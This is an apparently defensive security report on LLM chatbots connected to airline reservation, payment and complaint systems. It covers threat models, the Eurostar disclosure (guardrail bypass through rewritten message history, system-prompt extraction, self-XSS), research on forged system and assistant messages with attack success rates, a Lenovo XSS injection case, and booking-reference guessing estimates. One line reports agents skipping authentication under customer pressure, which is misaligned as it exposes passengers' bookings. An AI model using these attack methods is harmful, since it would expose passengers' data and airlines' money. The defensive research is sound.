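# Security of airline chatbots connected to booking, check-in and complaint systems

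## What an airline chatbot connects to and why attackers want access

An airline chatbot is a program that answers passengers' requests on the airline's website, in its app or through a messaging service such as WhatsApp. Newer ones use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text, to produce their replies. Some only answer questions, such as those about baggage allowances. Others can look up a passenger's booking, cancel a flight or start a refund, because the airline has connected the model to its reservation, check-in, payment and complaint systems. Any chatbot can embarrass an airline with a wrong answer, but one connected to these systems can also reveal another passenger's travel plans or give away the airline's money.

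### One request from start to finish

When a passenger types "move me to the evening flight" in the airline's app, the chat window does little more than send the message, usually with the conversation so far, to a server that the airline or its chatbot supplier runs.

The server then assembles a single text as input for the model. This text normally opens with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on matters such as tone and fare policy. The prompt is followed by a list of the functions the model can call, some facts about the signed-in passenger, and the conversation so far. The facts about the passenger can be quite specific. For example, Delta's assistant, Delta Concierge, recognises a customer's nearest upcoming trip so that the customer doesn't have to search for the reservation first, according to *More control, fewer taps*, Delta's announcement of the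 assistant's wider release.

If the text does not yet include the booking, the model produces a tool call instead of a reply. A tool call is a structured request to run a function with certain arguments, such as "find bookings" with this customer number. Ordinary software, not the model, runs the function by passing the request to the reservation system through an API, the interface that one program offers to another. Developers can build this link with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data through separate servers. *Airlines in the agentic age*, a 2026 white paper from Amadeus, a Spanish company that supplies airlines with reservation systems, describes MCP as a wrapper that lets AI agents understand and use existing APIs.

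The reservation system returns the booking record, also called the passenger name record or PNR, which holds names, flights, contact details and remarks. The server adds the record to the text the model reads. The model can then request the later flights and the price of a change, and offer the passenger a choice. When the passenger picks a flight, the model issues another tool call to change the booking. Its arguments are the booking reference (the short code that identifies the record), the flight to drop and the flight to add.

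If the new flight costs more, someone has to pay the difference. Amadeus describes a similar case, a passenger buying an extra in a chat, in which the software either charges a card already on file or puts a payment link in the conversation. Either way, the model triggers the payment and the order, but other systems carry them out and track their state. Once the payment goes through, the reservation system updates the record. A passenger who has already checked in also needs a new seat and boarding pass from the departure control system, which also handles check-in and bags.

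Last, the model writes the reply. The reply is generated text, so it can describe a change that the reservation system rejected. The only way to confirm the change is to check the booking record.

The model holds neither tickets nor money, so an attacker who steers it gains access to the data the server has already put into its context and the functions the surrounding software will run when the model calls them. The possible damage depends much more on that software than on the model.

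### How a language model differs from a web form

Airlines connected chat windows to bookings before they had LLMs. Asia Business Daily's *Korean Air Launches KakaoTalk Chatbot Consultation Service 'Daehani'* describes a 2020 chatbot that let passengers click through prepared menus and, after logging in, manage reservations, ask about their miles and check in. It had access to much of what today's assistants can access, but it worked like a web form. A programmer had decided in advance what each button did and where each piece of typed text went, so an instruction to issue a refund, typed into a surname field, would be treated as a surname.

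An LLM removes both of these fixed points. First, it receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, which includes the system prompt, the passenger's message, the booking record and any complaint or web page that the software has fetched. Developers label the parts and train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, but the model learns this only as a tendency, and no mechanism inside it enforces that priority. Database programmers faced a similar problem with forms and largely solved it by sending commands and values separately, but LLMs have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from data.

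Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in material the model reads rather than from the user. Two cases from outside aviation show the effect in commercial products. In 2024 the security firm PromptArmor found that prompt injection could expose data from private channels in Slack AI, an assistant built into a workplace messaging service (OECD, *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data*, 2024). A year later researchers combined prompt injection with a web flaw in the computer maker Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. An attacker could have stolen session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, and possibly reached company systems (OECD, *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks*, 2025). Both companies have since patched the flaws.

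The model also infers from the conversation which function to run, such as a lookup, price quote, cancellation or refund, and fills in the arguments itself. A misunderstanding or manipulation can therefore produce a well-formed request for the wrong action, which the reservation system has no obvious basis for rejecting. Suppliers acknowledge the underlying problem. In Amadeus's white paper, Alexandre Sbragia, a senior engineering executive at the company, writes that AI works with probabilities and is therefore too unpredictable and imprecise to run an airline's core processes by itself. He recommends integrating it tightly with trusted systems of record. This improves accuracy because the model then works from real bookings and prices, but it also adds security risk because each integration gives a misled model access to another system.

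### What the connected systems hold

The table lists what an airline typically keeps in each system and what an attacker might want from it. Airlines divide the data differently, and some use one supplier for several of these systems.

| System | What it holds | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | Booking records: names, flights, contact details, remarks, ticket data | Knowledge of where someone will be and when; power to change or cancel the trip; the value of the ticket |
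| Departure control | Check-in status, seats, bags, boarding passes, often passport details | Identity data; another person's boarding pass; power to disrupt a journey |
| Loyalty | Member profile, miles balance, status | Miles, which buy flights; the personal details in the profile |
| Payment | Stored cards or references to them, past charges, refunds | Purchases on someone else's card; a refund to the wrong person |
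| Complaints | The passenger's account of events, attachments, claim status, often bank details | Compensation and vouchers; personal details; a place to leave text that a model will later read |

Past breaches show how much passenger data can sit in one place. IAPP's *Indian airline breach exposed 4.5M passengers* summarises an attack that affected nearly ten years of Air India passenger data: names, contact and passport information, and ticket and credit card details. Air India's data processor was SITA, a company that runs passenger systems for many airlines. Fortune's *Beware frequent fliers* (2021) reported that hackers had been inside some SITA systems for up to a month and had compromised travellers' data from several frequent-flyer programmes. Slashdot's *220 Million Traveler Records Exposed In Vietnam-Linked APIS Leak* (2026) described a larger exposure in September 2026 of more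 than 220 million passenger and crew records, with passport numbers, seat assignments and baggage references. The records were in a misconfigured database of advance passenger information, the details that governments collect about travellers before a flight. This was not an airline's departure control system, but the two hold many of the same fields.

Attackers can use stolen travel data for fraud as well as resell it. Marnie Wilking, chief security officer of the travel site Booking.com, described how they commit this fraud in an interview (Dina, 2026, *Booking.com's Marnie Wilking says AI can chain old bugs into fraud*). They send travellers deceptive messages in many languages and include personal details, which they often have to guess or find on social media. Some also steal travellers' logins and use them to make fake bookings. A genuine booking record would spare attackers the guesswork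 by giving them the traveller's name, flight, date and telephone number.

Attackers want miles, vouchers and refunds because whoever controls them can spend them. In November 2026, United Airlines announced that it would block customers' own AI agents and gave unintended use of miles as one of its reasons (Smalley, 2026, *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*).

### Four adversaries

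Different people want these things, and they start from different positions. A defence that stops one of them may do nothing about another.

Passengers seeking money have real accounts and bookings, so they pass login checks legitimately. They may want a refund on a non-refundable fare, a free change, a voucher, or compensation for a delay that does not qualify, and they try to get it by lying, claiming an exception, or repeatedly asking. Human agents have always dealt with such passengers, but a chatbot gives many people access to the same model at any hour, so an approach that works once may work for others. Individual losses are likely to be small and hard to tell apart from ordinary goodwill gestures.

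A person who wants access to someone else's trip may be a stalker, a former partner, a journalist or a petty thief. They want to read, alter or cancel a particular booking, and often start with a surname and a booking reference, which together open the record at many airlines. Both can be easy to get. *Amadeus airline data breach affects major carriers* (Grimaldi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 several Asian airlines disclosed unauthorised access to booking records that Amadeus handled for them, with about 53,000 bookings affected at Cathay Pacific alone. The breach mainly exposed names, booking references and flight details, according to *Cyber security breach at SEVEN Asian airlines* (Corry, 2026). For flights that had not yet left, a thief would therefore hold what many airlines accept as proof of identity. The affected data went back to August 2023, so much of it presumably concerned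 past flights.

A data thief wants records in bulk and might start with an ordinary account, a stolen login or just the public chat window. The risk depends mostly on the credential the chatbot uses to call the reservation system. If the chatbot has a service account, its own credential for accessing many passengers' records, one manipulated conversation may expose many other people's data. If it can act only with the signed-in passenger's rights, bulk theft through the chat becomes much harder. The thief can also bypass the model and attack the supplier that stores the conversations, which may be kept close to other valuable data. In an account of how Air India built its assistant, Microsoft says that the database service holding the assistant's conversations also serves most of the airline's other non-relational data, including booking data.

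The outsider who plants text never needs to talk to the chatbot, only to write something that the model will read later, for instance in a complaint, a profile field or a web page. The planted instructions then take effect in somebody else's session, with that person's rights, or in a tool that airline staff use. Wirths and Noack explain in *Customer Service Transformation at the Lufthansa Group* that when Lufthansa's chatbot, Elisa, hands a case to an employee, the employee receives an AI-written summary of what went before. A passenger's text can therefore pass through a model to a member of staff, who probably has wider access than the passenger does. The outsider can have any of the aims described above, and one person may fill more than one of these roles.

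### What deployed chatbots can do

How much an attacker could gain depends on which chatbot features airlines have switched on. The evidence comes mostly from press releases by airlines and their suppliers, which cover features reasonably well but give much less information about limits.

In several prominent launches, the model cannot act on existing bookings. Korean Air introduced an LLM-based chatbot in February 2026 that answers questions about the airline's rules and links to the relevant pages, according to Asian Aviation's *Korean Air launches AI chatbot for customer support* (2026). Aircraft Cabin Management's *Korean Air launches generative AI chatbot* reports that ticket purchases and reservation management are planned for later updates. The airline's menu-driven chatbot already offered these functions in 2020.

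Airlines have also begun offering services in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Virgin Atlantic's app there searches for flights, then sends the traveller to the airline's own site or app to book (Mowers, 2026, *Virgin Atlantic Becomes First Airline to Launch App Within ChatGPT*). easyJet added a similar service in October 2026, showing live prices and flight status in the chat but selling through its own websites (Adams, 2026, *easyJet Launches Flight and Holiday Search in ChatGPT*). That month, Southwest Airlines (2026) announced a ChatGPT plugin for discovering destinations and planning flights. Where the airline's own site completes the booking, a manipulated model can show a wrong price or a bad link, but it cannot change anyone's ticket.

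Other assistants read personal records or provide documents. Air India's AI.g is the best-documented example. On WhatsApp, it lets passengers download boarding passes, get copies of e-tickets, select seats and check the status of support requests, according to The Tech Panda's *Air India extends access to its Gen AI-powered virtual travel assistant AI.g*. Selecting a seat makes a small change to the booking, and a boarding pass is worth stealing. Microsoft's *How Azure AI helped Air India reinvent customer service* (2026) reports about 40,000 queries a day, and Air India (2026) put the total at 26 million in July.

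A security review first needs to establish whether a chatbot completes transactions itself or only provides links and instructions, which some announcements leave unclear. In an earlier list of digital improvements, Malaysia Aviation Group credited the Malaysia Airlines chatbot, Mavis, with generating links for check-in and bookings. Ada, which supplies the newer version, lists booking details, "check-in access" and seat upgrades, which could mean completed transactions or more links. Cebu Pacific's assistant, also from Ada, draws on the airline's databases for booking details and handles requests for itinerary changes, according to InsiderPH's *Cebu Pacific is 1st in Southeast Asia*. This could mean that the model makes the changes or that it explains how to make them.

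Delta's assistant can rebook or cancel a flight, submit a refund request and issue an eCredit (a credit towards future travel), all within the chat. It also shows bags, miles and existing eCredits. Airways gives August 10, 2026 as the date of its extension to all members of the SkyMiles loyalty programme. Delta says the assistant can cancel only a whole itinerary, not part of one, and still labels it "beta". The assistant is in the app and serves SkyMiles members, which suggests that passengers have to log in first. Delta does not explain in its announcement what further checks, if any, a refund requires.

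A year earlier, American Airlines' *Technology is making travel even easier this summer* (2025) described a test of a chat assistant that helps customers rebook when weather delays or cancels their flight. Amadeus was still testing a more capable voice agent when it published its white paper. The agent finds the booking, proposes options, processes the rebooking and initiates payment. A supplier's product matters more than a single airline's experiment because many carriers could adopt it, along with any flaw in its design.

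Airlines are also starting to automate refunds and complaints. Salesforce (2025) announced that Air India would use Salesforce's AI agents to speed up one class of refund issues, and by early 2026 the airline was also trialling agents that process a refund across several systems. At Lufthansa, software already checks many complaints and compensation claims fully automatically, and passengers wait about two days on average for an answer. Wirths and Noack do not say that an LLM makes those decisions, and at least part of the work uses more conventional software. Lufthansa Group describes online claim forms that check entries for discrepancies. But the group's plan for 2026 to 2028 combines AI agents with end-to-end automation of rebooking, refunds and claims.

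It is uncertain how quickly the rest of the industry will follow. In the Amadeus white paper, Julie Shainock, who runs Microsoft's travel business, expects most airlines to move from exploration to real deployment within 18 months. Microsoft sells the technology, so her forecast warrants some caution. In the same paper, Icelandair's head of enterprise architecture speaks of "a handful of agents", each with a separate task.

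### Confirmed incidents

A web search and a news search in December 2026 found no confirmed case of someone using an airline's chatbot to reach a reservation system, or anything linking the Amadeus breach to a chatbot. This is fairly weak reassurance, because assistants that can cancel and refund bookings are new, airlines do not publish every fraud they suffer, and a refund that a passenger persuaded a chatbot to issue may look like any other refund in the accounts.

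The closest airline case predates LLM chatbots. Delta sued a chat supplier over a data breach. Skift (2019) reported that an intruder got into the supplier's system with an employee's login and altered the chatbot's code to capture what customers typed. The supplier had not required two-factor authentication. The intruder collected data directly from the chat window, without having to deceive a model or go through the reservation system.

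Cases with newer chatbots have been milder so far. In 2026 an airline's customer-service chat sent a passenger the internal prompt behind an AI-written message of sympathy. View from the Wing's *Airlines Are Using AI To Manufacture Empathy Instead Of Solving Problems* treats the episode mainly as a joke at the industry's expense. The closest parallel in passenger transport involves the rail operator Eurostar, which has fixed several flaws that security researchers found in its chatbot and says customer data was never at risk, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*.

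## Weaknesses in the chat window and its message history

*Eurostar AI vulnerability* (Donald, 2025) describes four flaws in the chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. Ross Donald, of the security firm Pen Test Partners, tested the chatbot under Eurostar's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders look for flaws within set rules. The chatbot had no access to customer accounts, but the case matters to airlines because the flaws lay in the ordinary web software between the passenger and the model, which an airline chatbot also needs.

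### How Eurostar's chatbot checked its messages

Donald noticed that the chatbot refused every off-topic question in exactly the same words. A model's own refusals usually vary a little, so he suspected that a separate program was producing these. The network traffic confirmed that Eurostar had put a content filter (often called a guardrail) around the LLM to check text entering or leaving it.

LLMs don't store conversations, so the surrounding software has to supply the earlier messages every time. With Eurostar's chatbot, the passenger's browser sent the server the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, with each new message. Each message in the conversation had an ID, a label showing who wrote it, and a record of whether it had passed the filter.

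The server ran the filter on the latest message. If the message passed, the server added a signature, a code that the browser could not produce. The chatbot's replies went through the same process. When an approved message came back in a later turn, the server could use the signature to tell whether anyone had changed the text. Donald considered this a solid design, as long as the server checked every signature.

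The chatbot's filter checked only the latest message. A user could therefore send a harmless new message and rewrite an earlier one in the same request. The server would pass the rewritten text to the model as approved context, even if the filter had refused the earlier message. The user wouldn't need to break into the server, because people can always change what their own browser sends.

### What the other findings demonstrated

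After getting past the filter, Donald used prompt injection to obtain the name of the underlying model and then the system prompt. The system prompt revealed how the chatbot was built, but he did not obtain any other customer's data.

The prompt included an instruction to write links to help articles in HTML, the markup language of web pages. The chat window displayed the model's HTML without first removing code that the browser could run. Donald got the model to write a small, harmless script, and his browser ran it. This kind of flaw is called cross-site scripting (XSS). Donald had shown only the mildest form, "self-XSS", in which users can attack nobody but themselves.

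The server also did not verify conversation IDs. Donald replaced the long random IDs with simple values, and the chat still worked. If the server also stored chats under these IDs and loaded them for anyone who supplied the right one, an attacker might have been able to leave a script in a conversation that another customer later opened. Donald did not try this because it would have broken the programme's rules, so he did not establish whether one customer could have reached another's chat.

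Donald reported the flaws to Eurostar on 11 June 2025 and followed up a week later, but received no reply to either message. Eurostar then moved its reporting programme to an outside provider, and at the end of July it told his firm that it had no record of the report. At one point it suggested that the firm was attempting blackmail. In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar calls the chatbot an experimental service and says that it dealt promptly with any issues found in early testing. Donald writes that Eurostar eventually fixed the flaws, although he was unsure whether every fix was complete. A seven-week delay in reading such a report would be more serious if the chatbot could issue refunds.

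### Was it a vulnerability?

Michael D'Angelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing LLM applications against attack, objected that most of these findings were not vulnerabilities. He generally reserves the word for cases where someone has crossed a security boundary, such as a login or the separation between two users' data, with demonstrated harm. He argued that bypassing the filter on a public help chatbot that has no tools only lets a user steer the model with different text, which is possible with any LLM. He also saw little harm in the leaked prompt, since Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. The unverified IDs might have exposed other people's chats, but Donald hadn't shown that they did. D'Angelo accepted the HTML flaw as a real but low-severity bug.

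OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a foundation that publishes widely used security advice, holds that operators should not treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. The danger comes from relying on the model to enforce permissions. If an airline wrote its refund limit into the prompt and enforced it nowhere else, it would have a problem even if the prompt never leaked.

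The two men disagree less than their headlines suggest. Donald wrote that the issues "weren't desperately serious" because the chatbot could do so little, but he was concerned about what Eurostar might connect to it later. D'Angelo lists what would have made the findings serious: reading another user's bookings, changing a booking, issuing a refund, or running a script in a support agent's console. Airlines are now letting chatbots do several of these things.

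D'Angelo seems right about the severity of what Donald demonstrated in 2025. D'Angelo's test is less useful to an airline planning its next release, because a team that adds rebooking to a working chatbot may well leave the message handling as it is. The lack of proof that other customers were harmed is also weak evidence about the ID flaw, since the rules kept Donald from looking for such harm.

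### Forged history in other chatbots

Other chatbots have also trusted the browser's version of a conversation, as Eurostar's did. In *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), Kaya, Landerer and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 17 plugins that website owners can use to add a ready-made chatbot to their pages. They installed each plugin on a test site and inspected its traffic. They also searched a public archive of web pages from August 2024 and found the plugins on 10,417 websites, including those of some international airports.

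Eight of the 17 plugins, used by about 8,000 of these websites, accepted the conversation history from the browser without checking that it was genuine. An earlier poster from the same project, *Wild Chatbots*, by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, reports 8 of 20 plugins and just over 1,500 websites. It used a different scan, which found only 3,094 chatbot sites.

Models are trained to put the operator's instructions first, but this training relies on a role label on each message ("system" for the operator, "user" for the customer and "assistant" for the model's own replies). Forging works well because the training helps much less if customers can write the labels themselves. Seven of the eight plugins accepted forged messages in both the system and assistant roles, and none showed any sign of the forgery in the website owner's dashboard.

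Kaya and colleagues tested the effect on 300 live websites that used the most popular plugin. When they only asked for the system prompt, 1% of the chatbots revealed it. When they also inserted a forged message, 56% revealed it if the message had the system role and 55% if it had the assistant role. The researchers had no copies of the real prompts, so they judged by hand whether each answer looked like a system prompt.

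A leaked prompt may do little harm, as D'Angelo argued, but the researchers also tested attacks on tools in a simulated shop, using 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The chatbot could post a fixed kind of notice to one channel of the company's internal messaging service. The attacker wanted it to post a malicious link in a channel the whole company could read.

The table gives the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved this goal), averaged over the models. The researchers ran each combination of model, prompt and role ten times.

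| System prompt | Attack typed as an ordinary user message | Attack placed in a forged assistant message |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 37% | 48% |
| Told to stay within its role | 38% | 67% |
| Also told not to write code | 37% | 71% |

Stricter prompts did not protect the tool, although they reduced attempts to make the chatbot do unrelated work such as coding. The averages also hide large differences between providers. An attack in an ordinary user message succeeded against Google's models every time, so forging messages gave the attacker almost no advantage. Forgery made the most difference with OpenAI's models, where the ordinary message almost never worked but a forged assistant message succeeded in about 35% of attempts under the stricter prompts.

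The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better, though a server that fails to check the history has the same flaw whichever model it uses. The researchers also left out enterprise products such as Zendesk, which they consider generally less prone to these problems. Large airlines are more likely to buy such products or build their own, so the 8 in 17 figure is not an estimate for airlines. Still, Eurostar is a large operator, and its chatbot had a closely related flaw despite its signatures.

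An attacker might forge an earlier reply in which the chatbot appears to have confirmed the passenger's identity or promised a refund. If the history also includes tool results, the attacker might forge a report that a payment went through. The model cannot distinguish such messages from genuine ones on its own.

### Unsafe display with account access

The display flaw is also more serious when the chatbot runs inside a customer's account. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a test of a live business bank whose chatbot could look up transactions and add payees. The researchers, who were customers of the bank, got their first script to run within two minutes of using the chatbot.

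The script ran inside a signed-in banking session, so it could send requests to the bank as the customer. In the demonstration, it fetched only the user's email address. The researchers judged that the bank's extra login checks were the only remaining barrier to emptying the account. Limits on the chatbot's tools would not have stopped the script, because it sent its requests straight from the browser without going through the model. In an airline's app, a similar script could probably request whatever the app can show or change, such as a boarding pass or a booking.

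The bank first classed the flaw as affecting only the user who triggered it, much as D'Angelo had classed Eurostar's, but revised that assessment after the researchers explained further. They had shown that a third party could supply the script in a document or payment reference that the customer then asked the chatbot to read. In the payment demonstration, however, the customer's own message still contained some of the instructions. The bank fixed the flaw two days after the report.

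Staff who read transcripts are also exposed. In the Lenovo case, described in Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), the model wrote HTML that Lenovo's server saved in the conversation. The attacker then only had to ask for a human agent. When an agent opened the chat, the agent's browser would run the HTML and send the session cookie to the attacker. The attacker could then use the support system as that agent and perhaps read other customers' chats.

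An airline's support agents can usually open many passengers' bookings, so a stolen agent session is far more useful to an attacker than a stolen passenger session. Lufthansa replaces the transcript with an AI-written summary when its chatbot hands over a case, but this alone doesn't remove the risk, because the summary is also model output.

### Repairs

The simplest way to prevent forged history is to keep the conversation on the server. The browser then sends only the new message, and the server adds it to its own record. In *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of healthcare agents, this change eliminated the route attackers could use to alter prompts in transit.

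The maker of the most popular plugin in the Santa Barbara study did the same within about two months of hearing about the flaw. That change covered roughly half of the affected websites. The maker of the second most popular plugin replied that some customers' workflows depend on editing messages, and only added a warning in the log. By the time of the paper, the other six had either not replied or not yet fixed the flaw.

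If the history has to pass through the browser, the server needs to check every message on every request. Donald recommends a single signature that covers the text, the filter's verdict, the message ID and the conversation ID. Without the conversation ID, a user could copy a signed message from one chat into another and it would still pass the check. Tool results need the same protection. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) points out that an agent will still accept a forged tool result if it verifies only its stored memories.

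Storing the message history on the server prevents the passenger's browser from altering it, but someone who breaks into the database still can. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) tested a check for such changes in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*. At each turn, the software computes a short fingerprint of the stored history and compares it with the one from the turn before. For each model they tested, the check caught all 126 alterations and raised no false alarms. The researchers stress that it proves only that the text is what the system stored. If a passenger falsely writes that an agent promised a refund, the server will preserve that claim. Neither server storage nor the check stops prompt injection in a new message.

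The server should also create conversation IDs, tie each one to a passenger's session and reject it if anyone else sends it. A long, random ID is harder to guess, but it offers no protection once somebody has seen it in a log or a shared link.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user, whose text may be hostile. On a web page, this means encoding the output before displaying it, so that a script appears as text instead of running. The bank appears to have made this fix. An airline that wants clickable links in its replies can permit a short list of safe elements and remove everything else. Blocking known attacks gives weaker protection. Something in the bank's system stopped a common form of script but let a rarer one through.

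OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, a set of rules that limit where the browser can load a page's scripts from. The bank had no policy that would have stopped the researchers' script from loading more code from an outside server. An airline should apply the same protections wherever it shows the model's text, including the agent's console and any emails built from the conversation.

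## Proving who the passenger is and which bookings they may touch

Tying a conversation to one session protects a passenger only if the airline knows who opened the session. Many airlines still accept a surname and a booking reference as proof of identity, and a chatbot can easily end up relying on the same check. Even after a proper login, the airline still has to decide which bookings the person may read or change. The model should not decide who the passenger is or which bookings they may access.

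### Booking references as passwords

In a 2016 conference talk, *Where in the World Is Carmen Sandiego?*, Nohl and Nikodijevic examined how well the travel industry protected booking records. Airlines and travel agencies share these records through a few large databases. Three companies, Amadeus, Sabre and Travelport, handled more than 90% of flight reservations at the time, according to *Legacy booking systems disclose travelers’ private information* (2016), a summary from Nohl's security firm, SRLabs.

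These databases used the booking reference in place of a password, although airlines printed it on luggage tags and encoded it in the barcode on boarding passes. During the talk, Nohl opened a traveller's booking on Lufthansa's website using details from a photo she had posted on Instagram that day. United had issued the ticket, which also covered flights on Alaska Airlines, so there were probably other ways to open the booking.

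Passengers can do little about a leaked reference. The booking system assigns the code, and Fortune (2016) reported that travellers could not secure it themselves. They also couldn't find out who had viewed their booking, because the systems kept no log of this. The code also appears in confirmation emails, which people forward to colleagues and relatives.

Anyone with the code and the surname could usually see a phone number and email address, and often passport details. SRLabs also lists free flights, vouchers from cancelled trips and diverted miles among the possible abuses. Boing Boing's *It's surprisingly easy to alter anyone's airline reservations* (2016) describes how the researchers, working with a German television station, moved a reporter onto a politician's flight and into the seat next to the politician.

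American Airlines required a first name as well as the surname and booking reference, but Nohl and Nikodijevic found another travel website that revealed the first name to anyone who had the other two. Pakistan International Airlines required only the reference.

In 2019 the researcher Noam Rotem found a different flaw in Amadeus's online booking system while booking a flight with the Israeli airline El Al. El Al had sent him a link to his booking, and changing one value in the link opened other passengers' records (Kane, 2019, *Major Security Breach Discovered Affecting Nearly Half of All Airline Travelers Worldwide*). Each record supplied the name needed to log in to El Al's customer portal, where Rotem's team could change seats, claim the miles and replace the email address and phone number. A thief who replaced these contact details could then have cancelled or changed the flight through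 customer service.

SecurityWeek's *Flaw in Reservation System Impacts Many Airlines* classifies the flaw as an insecure direct object reference. The server lacked object-level authorisation, which checks whether a user may access a particular record. Kane writes that all 141 airlines using the system had the flaw until Amadeus fixed it. Kane's account contains no evidence that criminals had exploited it, although the title uses the word "breach".

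Protections have improved since 2016, but unevenly. Around the time of the talk, Amadeus shut down an older lookup website and put a captcha (a test meant to stop automated requests) on a newer one, and Air Berlin added a captcha too. But when Rotem's team ran a small guessing script in 2019, they met no protection until Amadeus responded to their report. SRLabs had recommended a password that passengers could change, but many airlines still do without one. Delta has gone further than most by having its assistant make changes only after a customer signs in to the SkyMiles programme, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026). Passengers who book without an account need another route.

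### How many guesses a thief needs

A thief who will accept any passenger's booking can pick a common surname and guess references. If a reference has six characters, each drawn from a set of 32, there are 32⁶, or about 1.07 billion, possible codes. If 10,000 live bookings share the surname, about one code in 107,000 matches one of them, so random guessing takes about 107,000 attempts on average, with an even chance of success after roughly 74,000.

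These inputs are illustrative, and real systems have done worse. In 2016 Sabre's codes contained no digits, which left about 309 million combinations. Nohl and Nikodijevic tried 1,000 random Sabre codes with the surname Smith and found five current bookings, or one per 200 guesses. With only five hits, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 90 to one in 600, but even one in 600 is far easier to guess than one in 107,000. Nohl suspected that Sabre kept old records for a long time, which would have filled up the available codes.

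Two of the three big systems also issued codes in sequence, so someone looking for a particular person's booking had far fewer codes to try if they knew the day it was made.

The table shows what different limits do to the illustrative estimate of 107,000 guesses.

| Limit on wrong guesses | Attacker's resources | Average time to a hit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 guesses a second | 18 minutes |
| 10 an hour from each internet address | 1 address | 15 months |
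| 10 an hour from each internet address | 1,000 addresses | 11 hours |
| 100 a day for each surname | Any number of addresses | Nearly 3 years |

Limiting requests per internet address mostly stops amateurs, because anyone can rent more addresses. Amadeus introduced a limit of about 1,000 requests per address shortly before the 2016 talk. The researchers ran their tests from Amazon's cloud, where new addresses were easy to get, and 107 addresses would be enough for the requests estimated above.

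A limit on lookups per surname works much better against an attacker who tries only one name. One who rotates through 100 common surnames would still find a valid booking in about 11 days, so the airline also needs an alarm on the total number of failed lookups. A vandal could also use up the day's allowance for Smith and lock out every real passenger with that name, so requiring further proof after the limit is better for passengers than refusing outright.

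A chatbot complicates limits on lookups because its requests reach the reservation system from the airline's own servers. A limit by IP address then treats all chats as coming from one visitor, and an engineer who notices that it blocks real passengers may exempt the chat server. Attackers could then make unlimited lookups through the chat, even if the website is protected. Lufthansa had a similar gap in 2016, when its main site presented a captcha after a few lookups but its mobile site had none. Lookups through the chat should count towards the same totals as lookups on the website, and the chat server should pass along a session identifier so that the airline can distinguish one person making many guesses from many ordinary customers.

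### The confused deputy

Better logins stop strangers from posing as passengers. They don't stop a genuine, signed-in passenger from using the chatbot to reach somebody else's booking.

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described the "confused deputy", a trusted program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write to a protected directory. When a user told it to save some output under the name of the system's billing file, the compiler used that permission to overwrite the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but nothing in the request showed whose authority the compiler should use.

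A chatbot that opens every passenger's records with one service account can make the same mistake. The alternative is a delegated token, a short-lived credential that lets the chatbot act only with one signed-in passenger's rights. The table shows what happens under each design when a signed-in passenger types a stranger's booking reference.

| Step | Service account | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|
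| Sign-in | The chat server notes who the passenger is | The chat server also obtains a token that names the passenger |
| Tool call | The model requests a lookup of the stranger's booking | The model requests the same lookup |
| Credential | The chat server attaches the chatbot's own credential | The chat server attaches the passenger's token |
| Check | The reservation system confirms that the chatbot may read bookings | The reservation system checks whether the named passenger may read this booking |
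| Result | The stranger's record enters the text the model reads | The reservation system refuses, and the model has nothing to reveal |

The model does the same thing in both columns. Nobody has to trick it, either, since a mistyped reference would be enough.

An airline can make a service account safer by having the chat server check whether the passenger may access a record. Every function that touches a record then needs this check, and forgetting it in one function may expose the whole database to the chat. The security firm Tenable retrieved other customers' records from an AI travel agent it had built as a demonstration. With delegated tokens, a forgotten check in the chat server matters much less because the reservation system does its own check.

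That system must identify individual passengers, however, and older ones may be unable to. Nohl and Nikodijevic found that whole travel agencies, or at least whole offices, typically connected through one account, while travellers had no accounts. An airline with such a system would need to put a gateway in front of it. The gateway would read the passenger's token, check that the passenger may access the booking, and only then use the old shared login. If it skips the check, the gateway itself becomes a confused deputy, but it is one small program to review, and every channel can use it.

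### What the chatbot may do for this passenger

The permitted access is the overlap of three sets:

allowed access = the chatbot's scope ∩ the passenger's rights ∩ the present task

Suppose a chatbot can read bookings, change seats and cancel flights, and a passenger with one booking to Rome and another to Oslo asks for a window seat to Rome. For this request, the chatbot should only be able to read the Rome booking and change its seat. It should not be able to cancel the Rome flight or read the Oslo booking, even though the passenger has the right to do both and the chatbot has the functions. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, which means that each component gets only the access its current task needs.

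The present task is the hardest of the three to establish. If the model decides what the task is, anyone who manipulates the model can also change the task. Ordinary software can sometimes determine the task from what the passenger did outside the conversation, such as opening the chat from the Rome booking's page or tapping a button to confirm a change. For open-ended requests, an airline may have to use a less precise rule, such as read-only access until the passenger confirms.

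A delegated token keeps the model out of strangers' bookings, but without some limit on the task, a misled model could still cancel the passenger's own flight with full authority.

The passenger's identity has to come from the signed-in session, never from arguments the model supplies. A lookup function that accepts a customer number is risky because the model fills in the number, perhaps from something the passenger typed. A safer "find my bookings" function has no such argument, and the server adds the customer number from the session. Some functions do need a booking reference, for example when the passenger has several trips. The reference then only selects among the bookings the passenger may already use.

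Letting the model verify people in conversation, for instance by comparing a date of birth with the record, has the same weakness. In tests, some agents skipped authentication when a customer pressed them. Passengers without an account can instead receive a one-time code at the phone number or email address already in the booking and enter it on a separate screen, so that the code never reaches the model or the chat log. The server then links only that booking to the session.

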